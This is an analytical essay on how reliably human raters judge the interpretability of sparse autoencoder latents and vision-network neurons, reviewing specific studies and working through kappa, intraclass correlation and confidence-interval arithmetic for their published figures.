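Researchers can measure agreement between raters only if more than one person rates at least some of the same features. If they assign each feature to a single person, no coefficient can show whether a second person would have agreed, however many people took part.

The best-known rating studies of SAE features date from 2023 and 2024, and most collected one judgment per feature. That suited their purpose of comparing latents with neurons or one kind of SAE with another, because rating 200 features once gives a more precise average than rating 100 features twice. But nobody learns from single ratings how much the average depends on who did the rating.

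| Study | Raters | Who rated what | Can one calculate agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One co-author | One person rated everything | No |
| *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* | Five for one model, seven for another | Each feature had one rater | No |
| *Jumping Ahead* | Five | Each rater judged one feature from every SAE, possibly a different one | Not from the published results |
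| *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* | Two co-authors | They inspected every feature together | No |
| *Sparse Feature Circuits* | Number not given | Not given | Not from the published results |
| *From Input to Output* | Two researchers | Both rated the same 40 features separately | Yes |

### One person scoring everything

Bricken and colleagues thought their earlier work had focused too much on the strongest activations, so they sampled from 11 equal intervals between zero and each feature's maximum activation. A single rater formed one hypothesis about each feature as a whole, then scored each sampled interval against it. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

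The median interval from a latent scored 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same blinded person scored both groups, so his strictness cannot easily explain such a wide gap. A second rater would have had to judge the dashboards very differently to reverse the result.

The claim that the typical latent is interpretable is less secure, because it depends on how high the scores are. Bricken and colleagues considered features "quite interpretable" above a score of 8, a threshold they described as very subjective. If a stricter rater scored every latent five points lower, the median would be 7, below the threshold, but the rater would still find latents far easier to interpret than neurons.

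The 412 scores are also weaker evidence than scores for 412 separate features would be. Each feature or neuron contributed about two and a half intervals on average, and the rater judged all the intervals from one feature or neuron against the same hypothesis. If he misread a feature, all its scores could be wrong.

### Raters who divide the features among themselves

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* introduced an SAE design that uses separate calculations to determine whether a latent is active and how strongly. The researchers tested whether its latents were as interpretable as those of a standard SAE by comparing the two designs at 15 places in the language model Pythia-2.8B and 12 in Gemma-7B.

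The five Pythia raters each judged 30 of the 150 latents, one of each design at every place. Of the seven Gemma raters, six judged 24 of the 192 latents each and one judged 48. These counts add up to the total number of latents for each model, so each latent had only one rater. The raters saw the latents in random order and did not know which SAE they came from, but because of a debugging problem they rated Gemma's attention latents separately and so knew which part of the model these came from.

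The researchers counted "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2. They paired each rater's judgment of a standard latent with the same rater's judgment of a gated latent from the same place. A strict rater tends to give both latents low ratings, so subtracting one rating from the other removes much of the effect of strictness. The gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded that the gated latents were at least comparable to the standard ones.

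The researchers also tested whether the raters differed from one another. For Gemma, the differences between raters were larger than chance would usually produce (*p* = 0.03), but the evidence for Pythia was weaker (*p* = 0.13). They called this weak evidence that raters differed and a reminder that the labels are partly subjective. In the Pythia data, some raters also seemed to favor the gated latents more than others did (*p* = 0.05). Pairing would not remove such a difference, although one such result among several tests could easily be due to chance.

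These tests can detect only differences in how often raters give each answer. If two raters each say "Yes" to 60% of their latents, the test finds no difference between them, but they might have agreed no more often than chance if they had rated the same latents.

A study in which each rater judges many randomly drawn features can compare the raters' averages to estimate *R*, the differences in strictness, which is one of the variance components behind the intraclass correlation. If each feature gets only one rating, the study cannot separate *F*, the real differences between features, from *E*, the leftover variance, because a "No" may mean that the feature is uninterpretable or that the rater missed the pattern.

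Averages can still be informative, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. They do not cancel completely for yes-or-no judgments. Suppose a share *p* of the latents is really interpretable and a rater is right about any given latent with probability *q*. The expected share of "Yes" answers is

(1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*p*.

If raters are right 80% of the time, an SAE with 90% interpretable latents will appear to have 74%, and one with 70% will appear to have 62%, so a real difference of 20 points shrinks to 12. Rater error multiplies the difference by 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the probability that a rater is right. In a population where half the latents are interpretable, this factor equals the square root of kappa, so a kappa of 0.5 would shrink a 20-point difference to about 14 points.

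Rater error tends to make SAEs look alike, so unreliable ratings could lead a study to conclude that two designs are similarly interpretable even if they differ. Rater error is less likely to explain a large observed difference. Raters in the study of gated SAEs found one for the outputs of the model's MLP layers, where the gated latents scored 0.40 higher (90% interval 0.18 to 0.63). The differences elsewhere were close to zero.

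*Jumping Ahead* followed a similar procedure for three SAE designs trained on Gemma 2 9B. The researchers chose 81 SAEs, covering each design at three types of location, three layers and three levels of sparsity. Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, giving 405 ratings. The paper does not specify whether the five raters saw the same latent from a given SAE. If they did, the researchers could have calculated Fleiss' kappa from 81 latents with five ratings each. If they saw different latents, the ratings cannot be used to measure agreement on individual features.

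The three designs received similar ratings, but the study could have missed a sizable difference. Each design had 135 ratings. If about half were "Yes", the 95% confidence interval would be about ±8 percentage points for each design's share of "Yes" ratings and about ±12 points for the difference between two designs. If the raters were right only 80% of the time, an observed difference of 12 points would correspond to a real difference of 20.

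The researchers' intervals treat the ratings as independent draws, although only five people supplied them. Suppose people's rates of saying "Yes" have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of five people then has a standard error of 15/√5, or 6.7 points, from differences in strictness alone. Adding this to the sampling error widens the interval for one design's share from about ±8 points to about ±16. These differences affect comparisons between designs much less, because every rater judged all three.

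### Two people who decide together

For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, two co-authors jointly inspected 30 latents from each of 14 SAEs. They called a latent interpretable if they could find a clear explanation for it, a standard they describe as relatively high. For example, they looked for a clear pattern in all 20 of the strongest activating examples and throughout a random sample of weaker ones. They excluded latents that did not activate at least once in 100,000 inputs.

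Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, they judged between 60% and 97% of the latents interpretable, with an average of 80%. They published a 95% confidence interval for every layer. The interval is 41% to 77% for the layer at 60%, and 83% to almost 100% for a layer at 97%. The difference between these two layers is too large to be due to chance in which latents the pair sampled.

The intervals do not account for the possibility that another pair of raters would apply a different standard, which could move all 14 percentages in the same direction. The co-authors thought they might sometimes accept a polysemantic latent, or reject one whose abstract meaning is hard to see on a dashboard.

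Joint inspection probably catches some errors, since one person can point out an example that the other overlooked. But it yields a single verdict even when the two people disagreed at first, so readers can't tell whether both saw the pattern at once, one persuaded the other, or one gave in.

The pair could have measured their agreement with little extra work by recording separate verdicts before discussing each latent. With 420 latents, they could have estimated kappa fairly precisely. If each person had accepted 80% of the latents and they had agreed on 88%, kappa would have been 0.63 with a standard error of about 0.05. They could still have settled the disagreements afterward and reported joint verdicts.

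### Ratings from 0 to 100

*Sparse Feature Circuits* compared neurons with SAE latents using a finer scale. Raters saw the tokens on which a feature was most active, the output tokens most affected by removing it, and passages with its activations highlighted. They then described the feature and scored its interpretability and the complexity of its meaning, each from 0 to 100.

Some of the features came from random samples. Others were the 30 with the largest estimated effects on a task, either making verbs agree with their subjects or predicting a person's profession from a biography. The mean interpretability ratings were:

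| | Random sample | Verb agreement | Predicting a profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |
| SAE latents | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |

The researchers recruited the raters, whom they call crowdworkers, from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. The raters therefore had relevant training.

The published description doesn't give the number of raters, the number of ratings per feature, or any measure of spread or agreement. Without these, we can't calculate an ordinary confidence interval, but the limits of the scale allow a rough check. Scores between 0 and 100 that average 81.5 cannot have a standard deviation above about 39, and scores that average 52.8 cannot have one above 50. If each average came from 30 independently rated latents, the 95% interval for the 28.7-point difference would extend at most 23 points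 to either side. The gap between the profession latents and random ones would then be hard to attribute to chance in which latents were sampled.

The smaller gap between the verb-agreement latents and random ones is less convincing. With a more realistic standard deviation of 25 points, the interval would extend about 13 points to either side, more than the observed difference of 9.5. Both calculations ignore differences between raters, so the uncertainty would be larger if some people rated mostly neurons and others mostly latents, or if a few people supplied most of the scores.

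The high average for the profession latents also reflects which latents the researchers selected. Many features in that circuit detect gendered pronouns or names, which are easy to recognize. The random latents' average of 52.8 better represents the SAE as a whole.

The researchers in the study noticed that raters often described features by topic, as in "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. If several raters share this habit, they will agree on the wrong description, which makes their judgments reliable but not valid. The habit may also have lowered the ratings of the verb-agreement latents, since a rater who finds no topic could mistake a regular grammatical feature for noise.

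### Two researchers judging the same features

*From Input to Output* provides the kind of data the earlier studies lack. It describes DAFI, a system in which a language model writes three interpretations of each latent. The first describes the inputs that activate the latent, the second the outputs it promotes, and the third, called the functional interpretation, connects the two. For example, a latent might respond to words about cats and promote words such as "cute" and "lovely". Its functional interpretation would be that mentions of cats push the model toward affectionate language.

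Two researchers with experience of SAEs judged 40 of these functional interpretations without seeing each other's answers or the system's own scores. They rated plausibility from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The paper defines the five points for the language model that scores the same interpretations, but it does not specify whether the researchers used those definitions. A 3 means the connection is plausible but weakly supported, a 4 means representative evidence from both the inputs and the outputs supports it, and a 5 also requires it to be specific and free of obvious contradictions.

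The researchers also chose one of three labels for the relation between inputs and outputs:

- "Equivalent" means that both express the same concept. One latent responds to construction materials and promotes words such as "mortar" and "limestone".
- "Shift" means that the concepts differ but have an identifiable connection. Another latent responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu.
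- "Break" means that the evidence establishes no connection. A third responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

| Judgment | Raw agreement | Kappa | Rough 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, 1 to 5 | 92.5% within one point | 0.841 (quadratic weights) | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| Pass or fail | 92.5% | 0.826 | 0.53 to 0.96 |
| Relation label | 70.0% | 0.576 | 0.38 to 0.78 |

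The intervals are approximations calculated from the published figures. The first treats weighted kappa like a correlation, the second starts from an exact interval for the raw agreement, and the third uses the simple standard error for kappa. With only 40 latents, the pass-or-fail result is compatible with anything from moderate to almost perfect agreement.

The published figures for the pass-or-fail decision are precise enough to work out the underlying counts. An agreement of 92.5% means that the researchers disagreed about three of the 40 latents. A kappa of 0.826 is then possible only if one researcher passed 27 latents and the other 28, or if one passed 12 and the other 13. In either case, one researcher passed two latents that the other failed, and failed one that the other passed, so they were about equally strict.

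The same arithmetic gives a very different result for the relation labels, where the researchers disagreed about 12 latents. If they had used the three labels in the same proportions, chance agreement would have been at least one third and kappa at most 0.55. A kappa of 0.576 is possible only if one researcher used a particular label for exactly 12 more latents than the other did. In all 12 disagreements, therefore, that researcher must have chosen this label and the other researcher a different one. The other researcher chose the same alternative in 11 of the 12 cases.

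This looks like a consistent disagreement about the boundary between two categories. The paper does not identify the two labels involved, but some of its examples are close calls. It classifies a latent that responds to legal citations and promotes words such as "enacted" and "statutes" as a Shift, although the citations and the promoted words arguably both express the concept of legislation. A sharper definition might remove most of the disagreement, but it would not if the 12 cases were scattered misreadings.

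The two researchers' disagreement could affect one of the paper's main findings, that inputs and outputs are not equivalent for 70.7% of the latents with reliable interpretations. A language model assigned the labels behind that figure, with some review by the authors. If the researchers disagreed over "Equivalent" and "Shift", their estimates of the percentage in the sample of 40 would differ by almost 30 points. The estimates would be nearly the same if they disagreed over "Shift" and "Break".

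The high agreement on plausibility also comes from an easier task than the one in the earlier studies. Both researchers judged whether the evidence supported the same written interpretation, whereas raters of gated SAEs had to find a pattern themselves before deciding whether the latent was interpretable. A shared interpretation removes much of the disagreement that arises when one person notices a pattern and another does not. The two researchers also rated how well the separate input and output interpretations fitted, which is closer to the usual task, but the paper does not report their agreement on those ratings.

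### How the choice of features changes agreement

*From Input to Output* selected its 40 latents to cover several layers and to include low, middle and high scores from the automated judge, rather than drawing a simple random sample. The human ratings broadly followed those scores, so the sample contained both clear failures and clear successes.

A wider range of quality among the features raises reliability coefficients even if the raters behave exactly the same. Suppose the variance of two people's ratings within a feature is 0.3 on a five-point scale. In a sample where most features are similar and the variance between them is 0.6, the intraclass correlation is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3) = 0.67. If the researchers deliberately add poor and excellent features until the variance between features reaches 1.8, the correlation rises to 1.8/(1.8 + 0.3) = 0.86. Weighted kappa rises in much the same way.

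For the pass-or-fail decision, kappa would be lower if the latents were split less evenly between the two categories. In the main experiment, 200 of the 250 latents passed the system's tests for all three interpretations, so at least 80% passed the functional one. The two human raters split their sample more evenly, with about 69% of the latents in the larger category. Under a simple model in which both raters are equally accurate on every feature, their 92.5% agreement implies that each was right about 96% of the time. With the same accuracy, kappa would fall from 0.83 to 0.78 if 80% of latents deserved to pass, to 0.67 if 90% did, and to 0.52 if 95% did.

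Including latents with middle scores, by contrast, probably made kappa lower than it would have been with only the best and worst, because middle-scoring latents are more likely to be borderline cases on which careful people may disagree. To estimate agreement for the SAE as a whole, the researchers would need to calculate raw agreement and label frequencies separately for low, middle and high scores, then weight each group by its share of all latents.

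The selection of features also complicates comparisons between studies. Even the highest kappa between experts in the study by Kim and colleagues was well below the 0.826 for DAFI's pass-or-fail decisions. But their software favored ambiguous cases, while the DAFI sample included clear cases from both ends of the scale. The two groups of raters might have had much more similar kappas on features drawn at random from the same SAE.

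## Studies in which people name a feature in their own words

Raters who choose from a fixed list agree if they choose the same answer, but when they write their own answers, someone has to decide whether those answers agree. Suppose one person labels a feature "dogs" and another writes "floppy ears". They may have noticed the same pattern in a set of spaniels, or the first person may have missed that the feature ignores dogs with upright ears. Kappa isn't useful until someone has decided which answers agree, because it needs categories that raters use more than once.

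People often use different words for the same thing. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, two people favored the same term with a probability below 0.20. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, puts this probability at 0.07 to 0.18 for commands. To remove a file, people might try "delete", "erase", "kill" or "omit". Even with 20 synonyms for a command, the chance of a match was only about 80%. Synonyms also created false matches. In an application with 25 commands, two people who chose the same term meant the same command only 15% of the time.

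Feature labels might match more or less often than command names, but given these results, different wording is weak evidence that people understand a feature differently.

Wording also depends on context. In one of the studies Brennan describes, people in separate conversations chose the same term for a common object only 10% of the time, while partners within a conversation settled on shared terms. People who had needed a detailed name to tell one fish from several others often kept using it when only one fish was left. Raters who discuss features may therefore converge on the same words without independently seeing the same pattern. A rater who has just labeled five features about dogs may write a narrower label for the sixth than someone who sees only that one.

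### Human labels for vision networks

Much of the evidence on free naming comes from networks that classify or generate images. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) showed crowdworkers the 60 image segments that most strongly activated a neuron. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the theme in one of six groups ranging from simple elements and colors to whole scenes. About 60% of the neurons in each layer had a label that fitted more than 75% of the images. The share of images that fit a worker's label can be high even if another worker would have chosen a different label.

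In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) later asked other people whether these labels were right. Raters saw 15 highlighted images for each neuron and answered yes or no when asked whether a phrase described most of them. The researchers kept the neurons whose human label the raters accepted, then had a second group judge the same labels.

| Layer | Labels the first group accepted | Share of those the second group accepted | Rough kappa |
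|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 0.63 |

The kappas are estimates from the published percentages and assume that both groups would accept the same share *a* of all labels. If the second group accepts a share *c* of the labels the first accepted, then κ = (*c* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). The second group judged only labels the first had accepted, so its high acceptance rates overstate agreement about the network as a whole. Bau and colleagues suggest that people agree more about objects and parts, which appear in the highest layer, than about shapes and textures. The fifth layer has the highest kappa, but the fourth has the lowest, so agreement does not rise steadily through the network.

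These raters only had to judge a label they were given, not write their own, as with the plausibility ratings in *From Input to Output*. For one neuron, the human label was "horizontal lines" and Bau and colleagues' automated method chose "crosswalk". A rater who would have written "crosswalk" could still accept "horizontal lines", and the yes-or-no test would count that as agreement.

A much larger collection has several independent labels for each neuron. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, had three people describe each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks. They used the resulting 60,000 descriptions, called MILANNOTATIONS, to train a labeling system named MILAN. Each person saw the 15 images that most activated the neuron, with the active regions highlighted, and summarized them in one sentence. These are some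 of the labels:

| One person | Another person | A third person |
|---|---|---|
| the legs of animals | legs of birds and animals | upper portion of animal legs |
| chains, poles and animals | long, thin objects | brown snakes |
| whiskers of animals and flowers | items with many thin lines in a row | lines radiating out from a common nucleus |
| red objects | bright red and yellow objects | bright glowing areas that include yellow |

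The labels in the first row nearly match. In the second row, one person listed objects, another described their shape and a third named one kind of animal, though all three could have been looking at the same chains, poles and snakes.

Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to pair each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and then averages the similarities. Identical texts would score 1. People's descriptions scored an average of 0.17 to 0.27 against each other, depending on the network, while MILAN's scored 0.31 to 0.38 against the human ones on four networks. MILAN could score higher without describing the neurons better than people did, because a system trained on many people's descriptions can learn their most typical wording. Comparing its descriptions with several human labels at once might also raise its score.

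A later study, *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), found a more serious problem with such scores. It reanalyzed the labels for 103 neurons, chosen because at least two of their three labels were similar. It used BERTScore and two embedding models, CLIP, which links images with text, and the sentence model mpnet. Embedding models turn each text into a list of numbers so that related texts get similar lists.

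| Measure | Average similarity between human labels | Average similarity of "depictions" to human labels |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.788 | 0.786 |
| mpnet | 0.122 | 0.250 |
| BERTScore | 0.848 | 0.854 |

The right-hand column shows what happens if every neuron gets the single label "depictions". On two of the three measures, this word is closer to the human labels than they are to one another. Its overall averages also beat those of all three automated labeling methods in the comparison. (The BERTScores here are much higher than those of Hernandez and colleagues, probably because software can rescale the measure so that unrelated sentences score near zero.)

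The study attributes the result to noisy labels and disagreement between annotators, and concludes that MILANNOTATIONS is unreliable as a standard for comparing methods. Carelessness could be part of the explanation, since workers earned eight cents per label and typically spent about 30 seconds on each. But a measure that rewards "depictions" is also a poor test of whether people saw the same thing, and its scores cannot separate careless labels from good labels that use different words. Some of the variation may also come from personal habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), which studies explanations people wrote for other labeling tasks, treats each annotator's style as a consistent trait.

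The well-known studies of SAE latents did not report how closely different people's written labels matched. *C²R* used three annotators, but its figures compare them only with a language model, not with one another.

### Four ways to compare labels

Suppose an image classifier has a feature that fires only on dogs with floppy ears. Three people look at the images that activate it most strongly and write "animals", "dogs" and "floppy dog ears". How much do they agree?

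Exact matching gives zero agreement here because no two labels are identical. Ignoring plurals and counting shared words would make "dogs" and "floppy dog ears" a partial match, but "animals" would still share no words with either. Exact matching gives higher agreement when people use the same vocabulary, and it treats "dogs" and "canines" as a complete disagreement.

A match can also mean little if the label is very common. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined the expert-written labels of 722 latents from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where many latents share labels such as "plural nouns". The labels supply about 6.65 of the roughly 9.5 bits needed to identify one latent out of 722. The missing 2.85 bits correspond to a choice among roughly seven latents, so two people could write the same label after looking at different features. The annotator's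 notes recorded some of the differences, such as whether a "plural nouns" latent fired in algebra or in several languages, but comparing only the short labels would miss them.

Someone who did not write the labels can sort them into categories, and the researcher then calculates kappa or alpha. Zhou and colleagues did the sorting step when they mapped workers' tags by hand to the categories of an image database. The outcome depends heavily on how broad the categories are. The labels "animals", "dogs" and "floppy dog ears" all match if animals are a single category. In the six groups that Zhou and colleagues used, "animals" and "dogs" would both be objects and "floppy dog ears" an object part, so one pair out of three matches. With separate categories for animals in general, dogs and parts of dogs, no pair matches.

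Coding handles synonyms well, but the coder's judgment adds another source of error. At least two coders should sort the labels separately, without knowing which labels describe the same feature. Otherwise, a coder who expects two labels to match may broaden a category to include both.

A dictionary of concepts can help match some labels that differ in wording. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, compared two automated methods of labeling neurons. One method labeled a neuron "cdplayer" and the other labeled it "videoplayer". They searched the lexical database WordNet for broader terms that would cover both labels in such cases. Differences in granularity affected 12% of the concepts, but WordNet could unify only 4%. For example, it could not join "cushion" and "pillow".

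An embedding model can score the similarity of each pair of labels people gave the same feature, without sorting the labels into categories. Suppose it gives 0.80 for "animals" and "dogs", 0.75 for "dogs" and "floppy dog ears", and 0.60 for "animals" and "floppy dog ears". The average of 0.72 has no clear meaning without knowing how similar the labels of different features are.

Krippendorff's alpha can make that correction, with one minus the similarity as the distance. The average distance between the three labels is 0.28. If labels drawn from the whole collection have an average distance of 0.50, alpha is 1 − 0.28/0.50, or about 0.43. If those labels are worded alike and their average distance is only 0.30, alpha falls to about 0.06. The correction also removes the advantage of "depictions", because a word that everyone uses for every feature raises the similarity between labels of different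 features just as much.

Even after the correction, embeddings only measure how related two descriptions are. A model might place "dogs" closer to "cats" than to "floppy dog ears", although "dogs" and "cats" imply that different animals activate the feature.

A new person reads one of the labels and predicts which of 20 unseen images will activate the feature. Five images show floppy-eared dogs, three show dogs with upright ears, four show other animals and eight show no animals. A reader who follows the label literally will be right about 13 images with "animals", 17 with "dogs" and all 20 with "floppy dog ears".

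The same predictions can show how closely the labels agree in practice. "Dogs" and "floppy dog ears" lead to the same prediction for 17 images (a kappa of 0.67), while "animals" and "floppy dog ears" do so for 13 (a kappa of 0.36). Replacing a label with a synonym would not change the predictions as long as readers understood both the same way.

The scores depend on which images the test includes. If the 15 inactive images had all been landscapes and buildings, all three labels would have scored 100%. The reader's own mistakes also affect the scores, so several people should read each label.

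| Method | Result for the three labels | What raises the score | What the method can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No pairs match | Common, short labels | Synonyms |
| Coding by a third party | All, one or none of the three pairs match | Broad categories | Differences within a category |
| Embedding similarity | Average of 0.72; alpha of 0.43 or 0.06 | Related topics | Opposite predictions from related words |
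| Prediction | 65%, 85% and 100% correct | Labels that separate active from inactive test images | Differences that the test images do not cover |

Prediction is the best of the four methods for deciding whether a difference in wording matters, because it compares what the labels imply about the feature. Coding is more useful for counting how many features concern syntax, animals or some other subject.

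### When different labels are all partly right

Raters' descriptions could differ because some features have several meanings and each person described one of them. Hernandez and colleagues allowed for this by warning raters that the highlighted regions might show several different things. One neuron received the labels "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes", which overlap but don't match.

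Researchers can check this reply by asking each rater to mark the activating examples that their label covers, much as Zhou and colleagues did. If one label covers nine of 15 images and another covers the other six, the two raters have described different parts of the feature, and the labels together are better than either alone. If both labels cover the same nine images, they differ only in wording or generality, and neither explains the other six.

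The reply works better as a defense of the raters than of their labels, because someone who reads only the first of these labels would still be wrong about six of the 15 images, even though its writer saw something real. A possible remedy is to give each feature a list of labels. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* tried this with an automated method and obtained separate labels for one neuron's polka dots and metal textures. If people write such lists, researchers can measure agreement with a set distance, which takes into account the meanings the lists share.

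Some scoring rules discourage lists, however. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instructs a language model to give a low score to an explanation that combines different meanings, even if every example fits one of the listed words. This rule makes sense for finding features with a single meaning, but if it were used to grade raters, it would penalize someone who had correctly noticed two meanings.

### Codebooks and the limits of a reliability figure

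Qualitative researchers have long faced the same problem with interviews and field notes. They often use a codebook, which lists and defines the permitted categories and gives rules for borderline cases. A codebook for features might include a rule that raters choose the narrowest category that covers at least 80% of the activating examples. That rule would help the three people in the dog example, who may have disagreed only about how specific to be. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* also recommends agreeing on how to resolve disagreements and recording every change to the codebook.

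Researchers do not always need to measure agreement, though. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, reviewed papers from two conferences on how people use computers and found reliability figures in only about a ninth of the qualitative ones. They consider such figures useful when several people apply an existing codebook or when the results are quantitative, but advise against them when developing the categories is part of the research. They also warn that aiming for high reliability can make researchers less sensitive to nuance.

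A claim that 30% of an SAE's latents concern grammar is quantitative, so at least two people should independently apply the same definition of grammar to the same latents. They should use latents that played no part in writing the codebook, because discussing the ones that did may have taught them to agree about those particular cases.

A fixed codebook can hide discoveries when people explore unfamiliar features. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fires on ordinary text encoded in base64, and a codebook with a single "base64" category would have hidden that discovery. A researcher can test the more precise label by encoding some ordinary text and checking whether the feature fires, so a low agreement score would be no reason to reject it.

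## Studies in which people's judgments can be scored as right or wrong

Some studies ask raters a question whose correct answer can be determined from the network's activations, such as which of five passages does not activate the feature. Researchers can then score even a single rater's answers, which they cannot do when they ask whether a feature is interpretable.

Accuracy also limits how much raters can disagree. If two people answer the same questions and each gets 92% right, they must agree on at least 84%, because their mistakes together cover at most 16%. At 65% accuracy, the minimum is only 30%, so researchers have to measure agreement separately.

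### Finding the word that does not belong

One such task comes from research on topic models, which find themes in large collections of documents using statistics. A topic assigns a probability to every word, and people usually judged topics by reading their most probable words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) turned this into a test. They took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another. Crowdworkers saw the six words in random order and picked the one that did not belong. With "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", most people readily pick "apple". A random guess is right one time in six.

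The study compared three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. Eight workers answered each question, and a topic's score was the share of them who found the intruder. The correlated topic model generally best predicted the words of unseen documents, but people found its topics the hardest to understand.

One topic consisted mostly of political words but also included "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words, so they agreed almost perfectly on a wrong answer. Random guessing would almost never produce this much agreement, so the fault lay with the topic and not with careless workers. When the wrong answers are scattered, it is harder to tell whether the topic makes no sense or the workers paid no attention.

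Chang and colleagues also made choices that affect what counts as coherent. They removed proper nouns because early trials required too much encyclopedic knowledge, and they told workers to attend to the meanings of words rather than their grammar or spelling. This instruction suits topics, but raters who followed it would find many language model features incoherent, because those features track plural nouns or strings of letters such as "coff".

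### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, devised a similar test for Inception V1, an image classification network. Each item was a feature map, which records where in an image the network detects a particular pattern. Participants studied reference images for one feature map, then saw two new photographs and had to choose the one that activated it strongly, so guessing would succeed half the time.

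The researchers tested which reference images help most. Some trials used synthetic images, which an algorithm generates to activate the feature map as strongly as possible. Others used natural photographs that happen to activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with natural ones. Without references, they did little better than chance. Natural images also helped more in a second experiment with 23 people. When participants saw only one reference image, they chose correctly 73% of the time with a natural image and 65% with a synthetic one.

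The participants also performed similarly. The published margins of error, which are two standard errors of the participants' averages, are 2 points for natural images and 4 for synthetic ones. With ten participants, this means that individual averages had standard deviations of only about 3 and 6 points, and some of that variation must be due to chance. In the second experiment, people who knew about such networks did not do significantly better than lay participants.

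Yet participants' impressions of how interpretable the synthetic images were varied greatly. People may therefore disagree about whether a feature is interpretable even when they are about equally good at predicting it. If so, some of the disagreement in rating studies comes from different standards rather than different abilities. But this evidence is indirect because each participant saw different reference and query images, so similar success rates do not show that two people would answer the same question the same way.

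The 92% is also close to a best case, because Borowski and colleagues took the two photographs from the extremes of activation so that participants could do as well as possible. Telling a strong activation from a moderate one would be harder.

Roland Zimmermann and two colleagues later used the same kind of task to compare nine vision models. In *Scale alone does not improve mechanistic interpretability in vision models* (2023), they reported that larger models were no easier for people to interpret, and that none of the nine was easier than Inception V1.

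### Finding the passage that does not belong

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose adapted intruder detection to SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Each question had four activating passages and one intruder, all 32 tokens long. The researchers highlighted the tokens on which the latent was active, and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder so that a lack of highlights would not identify it. They took the four activating passages from the same decile of the latent's activation distribution, so some questions tested only strong activations and others only weak ones.

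Human accuracy averaged 65% across 56 latents, compared with 20% for guessing, and was 78% in the highest deciles. Paulo and Belrose extended the study to 105 latents for the 2026 version, in which accuracy was 64% overall and still 78% in the highest deciles. People scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. They could therefore recognize a pattern in most latents without reading or writing an explanation.

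The raters were the authors, who knew SAEs well and had designed the task, so other people might do worse. They also saw several questions about each latent and could remember its theme from one question to the next. The random order of the questions would have weakened this effect but not removed it.

The score of a single latent is much less certain than the average score, because a person answered about 10 to 20 questions per latent. If their true accuracy on a latent is 65%, a score from 15 questions has a standard error of 12 points, so two equally interpretable latents could easily get scores 20 points apart.

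### Testing the correlation of 0.87

To measure inter-rater agreement, Paulo and Belrose had two people answer three to five questions about each of 40 latents. The two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87, which is surprisingly high for so few questions per latent.

Suppose that a rater's true accuracy varies between latents, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. A score based on *n* questions also contains sampling noise, with an average variance of [*m*(1 − *m*) − *s*²]/*n*. If two people have the same true accuracy on every latent but answer different, independently drawn questions, the expected correlation between their scores is roughly

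*r* = *s*² / (*s*² + [*m*(1 − *m*) − *s*²]/*n*).

With *m* = 0.65, *s* = 0.3 and *n* = 4, the noise variance is (0.2275 − 0.09)/4 = 0.034, and *r* is 0.09/0.124, or 0.72. The result depends on how widely the true accuracies vary:

| Spread of true accuracies, *s* | 3 questions | 4 questions | 5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23, as if spread evenly from 20% to 100% | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
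| 0.40, with every latent at either 20% or 100% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

An expected correlation of 0.87 would require nearly every latent to be either perfectly clear or completely unclear, but about half of the latents in the larger sample scored between 30% and 80%. Chance is another possible explanation, since a correlation from 40 latents is imprecise. If the expected value were 0.72, about 95% of samples would give a correlation between 0.53 and 0.84, and the observed value is just above that range. If every latent had five questions, the observed value would be at the upper edge of the range.

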